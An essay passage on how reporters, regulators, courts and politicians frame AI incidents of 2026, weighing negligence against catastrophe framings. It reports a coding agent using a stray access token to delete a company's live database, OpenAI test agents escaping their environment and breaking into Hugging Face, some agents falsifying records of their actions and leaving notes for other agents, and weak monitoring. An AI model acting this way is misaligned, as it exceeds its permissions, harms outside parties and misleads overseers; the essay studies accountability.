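The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without waiting for a victim to sue. Speaking about agents at a Reuters event on 25 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, people don't ask, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan reports that Ferguson also called human-like language about agents an attempt to shield companies from liability. Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) treated his remarks as a demand to hold the people who build and deploy AI accountable for what it does.

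The comparison works less well when a tool does something nobody told it to do. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in April at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database.

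Ferguson could still be right that people are responsible, because somebody gave the agent its access and somebody left the token where the agent could find it. But his principle doesn't determine which people are responsible. A court might have to choose among PocketOS, the maker of the coding tool, the cloud provider and Anthropic, whose model the agent used. OpenAI's case is simpler because it built the models and ran the test.

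Ferguson does not want new AI laws before seeing whether product liability and consumer protection law fall short. In April he had told members of Congress that the FTC should not become an overarching regulator of AI (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*).

His position is compatible with his dissent in 2024, when he was a commissioner and the FTC penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The agency dropped its order against Rytr after he became chairman. He had objected to punishing a developer for what customers might do with a general-purpose tool, but in July no customer was involved and the harm had already happened.

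By the end of September the FTC had opened an investigation covering OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reported that the agency planned to seek information and testimony from executives. Their testimony could provide information about management that METR's report lacked.

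An investigation can also raise security standards without a new law. Ferguson said that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan takes this to mean that companies will need tamper-proof records of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Since some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own actions, companies would have to keep these records where agents cannot access them.

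### Proposals to pace development

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's admission, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to create tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Like the 2023 extinction statement, the letter did not accuse any particular company.

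Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for companies that build the most advanced models. They would have to assess risks, allow outside tests and accept evaluators inside their laboratories, and the government could block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

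Several of these measures would also have helped prevent ordinary carelessness. An evaluator inside OpenAI might have noticed in May what the company's managers missed. But the waiting period would delay a careful company as much as a careless one, so it makes sense only if the danger comes partly from the speed of development itself.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that an industry has shaped to its own advantage. A compulsory delay could keep the leading companies ahead by slowing those that are catching up, which adds to the familiar worry about costs for small companies.

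The charge of regulatory capture has some merit, since Anthropic's head is proposing rules for Anthropic's rivals. But the plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own training, and the waiting period would apply to whichever company had the strongest model. Whether the plan amounts to capture depends on details such as who appoints the evaluators and whether smaller developers are exempt. If the costs fell only on the few richest companies, the law would be unlikely to keep out small competitors.

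Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported in September that Ferguson also doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits to development. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. The legal risk is real, because a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow down, according to the Bot Mutiny blog post *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

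If a company that believes the catastrophe framing slows down alone, it may only let a rival take the lead. A private agreement with rivals to slow down may be illegal, and asking for legislation exposes the company to accusations of regulatory capture. Legislation is still the best of these options for everyone else, because elected officials can change the company's draft and courts can enforce the resulting law.

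The government's response so far has been milder. On 29 September OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which asks companies to commission outside safety checks and track risks during training and use. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) notes that the accord has no compulsory timetable or penalty. Zweifel-Keegan thinks the FTC could still enforce such promises.

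### The lawsuit of 12 November

Four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November. The groups use both framings in one sentence of their complaint, objecting that no other industry may treat its development of "unsafe products — much less ones that could kill us all — as inevitable". Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes this suit alongside earlier ones by state governments, which similarly combine complaints about existing products with demands about future models.

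| Who sued | Whom | Harm alleged | What they want a judge to order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, June 2026 | OpenAI and Sam Altman | ChatGPT gave information to school shooters, offered guidance on self-harm and addicted young users | No new models without outside oversight, a request added in September |
| Eight states, October 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others | Financial penalties, and no self-improving models unless OpenAI can align them with human values |
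| Four nonprofits, November 2026 | Five developers | Hacking by agents, and the threat of catastrophe | No systems more capable than each company's best on 12 November, and no AI-run research into stronger ones |

The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. Private plaintiffs cannot collect damages under it, so the suit aims to stop conduct. Bot Mutiny lists the five practices that the plaintiffs want the court to declare unlawful. Three concern self-improving AI, the pursuit of AI at or above human level, and the use of systems that could cause a catastrophe. The other two, the use of systems that hack strangers' computers and of systems that can escape their developers' control, are much closer to what happened at Hugging Face.

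The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public health, safety or comfort. Whether a company knew of the danger can matter a great deal in such a case. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes even though they knew it was dangerous.

Courts generally let plaintiffs use a defendant's own statements against it, and a company whose leaders have publicly predicted a disaster will struggle to argue later that nobody could have foreseen one. The complaint quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and cites Amodei's estimate last year of a roughly 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, adds Musk's 2023 comment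 on Fox News that AI could lead to "civilization destruction".

Florida uses OpenAI's words in a similar way. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, argues that the company has admitted it cannot regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). In the state's original complaint, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs alleges that OpenAI pursued "the AI arms race" while "knowing the danger of ChatGPT".

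Broad warnings are weaker evidence than they sound. Altman made his remark seven years before ChatGPT came out, and he added that there would be great companies in the meantime, which suggests he was at least partly joking. Amodei's estimate reflects his own beliefs and doesn't show what Meta knew. A prediction about the end of the world is also little help in judging whether a particular test was likely to end in a break-in. OpenAI's internal records from May are better evidence of that than any number of interviews.

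The plaintiffs also have to show that the companies' conduct has harmed them. They say they have diverted resources from other work to deal with AI's dangers, and California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of injury in 2023 in a medical association's suit against the insurer Aetna. Suing over harm that has not happened yet is harder. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon* considered in September whether anyone could sue before a disaster, and lawyers were doubtful.

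Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of control problems persuasive but thinks the plaintiffs will find it much harder to win the injunction they want. He argues that the complaint tends to treat incomplete understanding of AI as an inability to control it. Nobody can predict with certainty how aircraft or medicines will behave either, he notes, and societies allow both because people can monitor and limit the risks. His comparison helps the companies less than it might, because regulators test aircraft and medicines before the public uses them.

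A judge may also think that elected lawmakers should decide such a large question. California courts can decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law when a case would require them to set complex economic policy. If a judge granted the order, someone would have to define "more capable", which is difficult when one model is better at coding and another at biology. The order would bind only the five developers, so Chinese laboratories and other American companies could continue. That limit matters much more if the aim is to prevent extinction than if it is to correct the five companies' conduct.

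Bot Mutiny had found no ruling and no response from the defendants by 13 November, and there was no news of a ruling in early December. Florida's request was also pending in mid-November. After Florida filed, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, so the pressure may have had some effect without an order.

### Politicians and their framings

The two framings do not divide politicians neatly by party. Uthmeier, a Republican, accuses OpenAI of knowingly harming children and asks a judge to restrict its future models. Ferguson, whom Trump made FTC chairman, uses the negligence framing but sees no need for new laws. Common Dreams reported in September that Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and a testing regime.

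The November lawsuit also involves people from both political parties. Matthew Platkin, who filed it, was attorney general of New Jersey under a Democratic governor, and Brendan Steinhauser, who runs one of the four groups, used to work as a Republican campaign strategist. Steinhauser combines the framings too, saying that executives have warned of catastrophic risks and continued anyway, although they admit they "cannot reliably control" the technology.

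The parties are more divided over slowing AI development. Trump has favoured rapid development to stay ahead of China and has mostly encouraged companies to police themselves, though Swenson reports that he is open to more guardrails. Democrats who won back control of Congress in November have stressed the need to regulate. But Uthmeier's request puts him closer to Van Hollen than to the White House, and voters in both parties support stricter rules.

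Accountability is easier for politicians of either party to endorse. The attorneys general who opened inquiries after the July attack came from both parties. An official can investigate OpenAI without deciding whether AI might kill everyone or telling voters that the country should slow down while China continues.

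## Warning about a danger while naming the companies responsible

Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a post that used both framings. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI. He accused them of racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and of "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press (2026, *'Gambling with our lives'*).

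Few warnings about extinction name companies so directly, though there are practical reasons to do so. The public mostly learns about incidents from the companies that caused them, a general warning doesn't identify who should act, and the people who know most usually have money or a job at stake.

### Blaming the company that owns up

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into outside systems. Even METR's investigation relied on transcripts that OpenAI provided. If the public judges companies by what they admit, it may punish the honest ones. Suppose two companies each have ten incidents a year, but one publishes eight and the other publishes one. Someone who counts headlines will think the first company is eight times as dangerous.

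A company that cares only about its own costs will disclose an incident if

D < q × S

where D is the cost of disclosing it, q is the probability that someone else will reveal it, and S is the cost of being caught after hiding it. With D at $20 million, S at $100 million and q at 10 percent, silence costs $10 million on average, so the company keeps quiet. Harsher criticism of companies that disclose raises D and makes silence more attractive. Governments and outside researchers can push the other way by raising q, raising S or lowering D.

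Outsiders sometimes discover an incident before the company discloses it. Hugging Face had detected the July attack, told the FBI and published an account before OpenAI admitted anything, so people who blamed OpenAI were hardly punishing it for coming forward voluntarily. But victims can report only what they notice, and some incidents have no outside victim. When an agent in training at OpenAI left the first note for other agents on 12 May, nobody outside the company could have known about it.

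Evaluators who work inside a company might notice such things. In September Anthropic committed to admitting independent evaluators, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, describes giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with four organisations. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The evaluators at both companies still depend on the company for access, and those at OpenAI can work only within an agreed scope.

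Mandatory reporting raises S because it makes hiding an incident illegal. California's SB 53 already gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. But the law counts loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, so it can exclude a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Legislators could fix this by also requiring companies to report unauthorised access to other people's computers.

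Aviation offers a way to lower D. Since 1976, NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has collected confidential reports of safety problems. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for a pilot who accidentally broke a rule and reported it within ten days, though the waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

A similar rule for AI might have protected OpenAI if it had promptly reported the agents' unauthorised activity in May, but not after the attack on Hugging Face. A prompt report would also have let other companies check their own tests for the same behaviour. The comparison is imperfect because a company can save time and money by neglecting precautions, whereas a pilot rarely profits from flying at the wrong altitude. A company that could escape penalties by reporting the same lapse every month would have little reason to fix it, so the rule would need to limit leniency for repeated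 lapses.

### Warnings that leave nobody to act

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on 6 September that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted him in a story about company leaders who want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint. Pachocki does not identify who is racing in that sentence, so a reader could agree with it without knowing what OpenAI should do differently.

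The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* had the same limitation. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that its signers included senior executives. Some of the people asking the government for help may therefore have had the authority to order better precautions themselves.

They reply that no company can fix the problem alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed the letter, said that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which each player does better by acting selfishly but all would gain from cooperating. The table gives invented payoffs for two companies, with company A's first in each pair.

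| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B each score one point more by racing than by slowing down, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 point each. They would have got 3 each if both had slowed down.

Suppose public anger lowers a company's payoff by 2 points if it races. If both companies face this anger, slowing down becomes the better choice for each of them. If only A faces it, A slows down and B races, which leaves A with 0 and B with 4. Blaming one company can therefore put a rival in the lead that is no more careful. Blame helps more when people hold every company to the same standard.

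But the game treats racing as a single decision, and a real company makes hundreds. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives raised one such decision in a letter to OpenAI dated 29 October. According to their account, which they took from The New York Times, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

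This account reached the public third-hand, and people at OpenAI may remember the exchange differently. If the account is accurate, competition explains why the executives were in a hurry, but they still chose to save time on monitoring. A reporter can mention both the competition and the executives' decision.

A warning can also name people other than executives. *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026) mentions an open letter in which Yoshua Bengio asked workers at the leading AI companies to consider leaving. The letter gives particular people something to do, unlike a warning to humanity. The request could backfire if the most cautious employees left, because they are the most likely to object to a dangerous test or tell outsiders about it.

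### Warnings from people with a stake

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied to Coxon that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He himself put the probability at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that it still had no plan for aligning superintelligence and that it was not clear it would get one.

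Both men had worked for companies that sell the technology they fear. The Associated Press article on Coxon noted that sceptics see such warnings as a way to make AI products seem all-powerful, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Polls had found that most Americans distrusted the leaders of AI companies, so audiences were likely to be suspicious of a warning from inside the industry.

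Executives who warn about AI are also accused of inconsistency. On 12 September, Dario Amodei warned that unless AI companies spent more time on safeguards, agents working as a swarm could be able to seize the internet within six to twelve months (Associated Press, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). Amodei runs one of those companies, Anthropic, and could order it to spend more time on safeguards on his own authority. He could answer that a rival would then take the lead, but that argument applies only to precautions that would slow Anthropic down a great deal. The accusation is weaker against a company that has halted some of its own work, as OpenAI did when it paused training its most capable models.

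On the PolCommTech podcast (*Season 8 Episode 3*, 2026), Jason Millar, who holds a research chair in the ethical engineering of AI at the University of Ottawa, discussed how incentives, regulation and engineering culture affect safety. He argued that policymakers should not assume engineers will get safety right. If so, an executive can sincerely fear a disaster and still run a company that neglects precautions.

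In defence of the insiders, they know things that nobody else does, and they can lose a lot by giving a warning. Coxon resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He still owned a stake in OpenAI, whose value might rise if his warning made AI look powerful or fall if it led to strict regulation. Hubinger kept his job, but saying publicly that his employer has no plan for its most dangerous product is unlikely to attract investors.

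A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a big tech*, defends the warnings differently. Most executives at the largest technology companies play down the risk of extinction, which would be strange if talk of extinction were the industry's strategy. This is good evidence against an industry-wide plot, but weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on AI far more than a company that also sells phones or advertising.

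People can also profit from reassuring the public. According to Slashdot's summary, the head of Nvidia, which makes most of its money from AI chips, spoke at a conference in September, where he argued against a slowdown and advised, "Run as fast as you can." A reader who ignored everyone with a financial interest would miss the views of most of the well-informed people on both sides.

Hubinger's admission about whether Anthropic has a plan to align superintelligence is better evidence than his estimate of the probability of extinction, although "more than 10 percent" is easier to put in a headline. He knows first-hand whether the company has a plan, but he does not have that kind of knowledge about extinction, which depends on systems that do not exist yet and on what governments and rivals do.

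Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that it would, because "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Stanciuc also reported that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake. Coxon can reasonably believe that racing at all is irresponsible, but he did not identify a precaution that Anthropic had skipped, which a court or an investigator would ask for first.

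### The dismissals at OpenAI

An employee who has seen a lapse can give investigators that kind of detail, but may lose their job for it. In early October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also OpenAI's technical contact with METR.

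OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several violations, but did not describe them. In a public statement on 9 October, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out".

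The researchers published a four-page letter on 8 October and gave more details in their own posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him in person, but not in writing, that the reason for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang wrote that the company accused her of opening an executive's email, but that it had given her the access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter also denied that they had leaked concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

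Constantin later added that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the attack. A company with secrets to protect has reason to dislike conversations that leave no record, but many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, and the setting does not show what anyone wrote. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to outsiders.

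Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the findings of OpenAI's internal investigation. The company may have had to keep some details private for legal reasons, but its vagueness made the dismissals more frightening to other staff. An employee who knows only that OpenAI walked its METR contact out of the building may decide to say less to METR, even if OpenAI's reasons were good.

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR. But OpenAI continued that work, and METR was one of the four organisations in its November agreements. The remaining worry is that staff may not talk freely to the evaluators.

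Whistleblower law would not necessarily have helped. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company. METR is a private non-profit, so SB 53 might not cover a conversation with its staff. The House Democrats asked Sam Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. Such a promise could protect more conversations than the law does, but OpenAI would still decide which information was too sensitive to share.

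### Combining the two framings

Coxon repeated his accusation at a New York city council hearing on 5 October, saying "Companies are being extremely reckless given the stakes," according to AFP's *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026). The phrase "given the stakes" connects the catastrophe framing to the negligence framing. In Learned Hand's formula for negligence, a larger possible loss justifies a more expensive precaution, so anyone who thinks AI could kill everyone should demand more care from the companies.

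The House Democrats similarly blamed the incidents on "alignment issues with your models", which implies that misalignment is real and that OpenAI is responsible for it. Heidy Khlaaf had objected that talk of autonomous AI excuses the company, but "your models" is hard to read as an excuse. In their letter, they asked OpenAI 11 sets of questions, including what the dismissed researchers had shared and with whom. They also asked the company to keep its most capable models paused until there was independent oversight. Someone could support the pause because they fear the models or because they distrust the company.

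Cal Newport's blog post *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* connects the framings differently. Newport rejects the idea that language models will improve themselves into something superhuman, but he thinks that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race "tend to care less about the damage" they do along the way. Coxon, who takes superintelligence very seriously, largely agrees that fear of losing could make a company careless. He described to Mills an "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that can help justify pressing on.

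Politicians and critics tended to respond to only half of the message. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and announced a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, arguing that the people building AI admit it "could threaten the future of humanity". His bill would apply to every developer, regardless of the precautions taken. Coxon also expected the opposite reaction, and he denied in his resignation post that it was a "marketing stunt".

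Some people who fear extinction thought the companies' own proposals were much too weak. In *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'*, Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported that David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, thought merely slowing development would not prevent a catastrophe. Someone who believes this would see even a careful company as part of the problem if it keeps building stronger systems, and might see an argument over which company was careless as a distraction.

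Naming a company can also be awkward among people who agree about the danger. Another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, criticises Anthropic for moving from internal research and cautious demonstrations to selling models to Amazon and the military. It also criticises 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, for still recommending jobs there. According to the post, many writers on the forum LessWrong support Anthropic's safety work, while people raise doubts about the company in side conversations. A community that sends its members to work at a company may find it harder to criticise that company openly.

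### What a careful incident report contains

Reporters can describe both the AI's behaviour and the company's conduct by stating who set the task, which precautions were missing, what the system did without anyone prompting it, and what remains unknown. The table applies these four questions to the Hugging Face attack.

| Question | Answer by 22 July 2026 | Answer by the end of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
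| Who set the task? | OpenAI, to measure hacking ability | Many agents had tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved |
| Which precautions were missing? | OpenAI had switched off safeguards on purpose | OpenAI had also failed to monitor the test properly, reportedly after staff warned executives |
| What did the agents do unprompted? | They got out of the test and broke into Hugging Face | About 700 took part in the attack, and some agents falsified records |
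| What remained unknown? | The dates, and whether anyone was watching | Who decided that better monitoring could wait |

Reporters had enough information for a balanced opening on the first day. It could have read like this:

> OpenAI said on Tuesday that AI agents it was testing for hacking skill had got out of a closed environment, found their own way onto the internet and broken into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had set the agents hacking tasks and deliberately switched off safeguards it uses in its products. It has not said when the break-in happened, how soon it noticed or whether anyone was watching the test.

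The last sentence matters most in the first few days, when the company's statement is almost the only source. Readers learn from it that the account is incomplete, and other reporters can look for the missing information. Reuters found the dates four days later.

Even a short headline can name the company and a known lapse, as in "OpenAI switched off safeguards in test; its AI agents hacked another company". This wording implies that the missing safeguards allowed the attack, which nobody had established by 22 July. A cautious editor could drop the first half and write "OpenAI's agents hacked another company during a safety test". That version still names OpenAI, and it doesn't attribute the word "rogue" to the company, which never used it.

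Reporters need to take care to name the right company. Fortune's headline on Coxon described his alarm at "what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab", meaning Anthropic. According to Mills, Coxon had worked there for only four months. The article correctly divided the three years between OpenAI and Anthropic, but someone who read only the headline would have blamed Anthropic for much that Coxon could have seen only at OpenAI.

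When a report includes an estimate such as Hubinger's, readers need to know that it is a personal judgment and what the speaker knows firsthand. A reporter could quote the figure and then ask Hubinger which of Anthropic's current tests lack a safeguard he would like them to have, since his answer would be easier to check than the figure.

Later claims about fixes deserve the same attention as the original incident. According to Constantin, OpenAI announced in late October that when it replayed the July activity, its new monitors flagged the Hugging Face break-in more than 30 hours ahead. This is encouraging, and it makes the earlier lack of monitoring look worse. But the engineers already knew what had happened when they ran the replay, and a monitor that raised an alarm over every test would also have flagged this one. A reporter should ask how many harmless tests set off the same alarm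 and whether anyone is on duty to respond to it.
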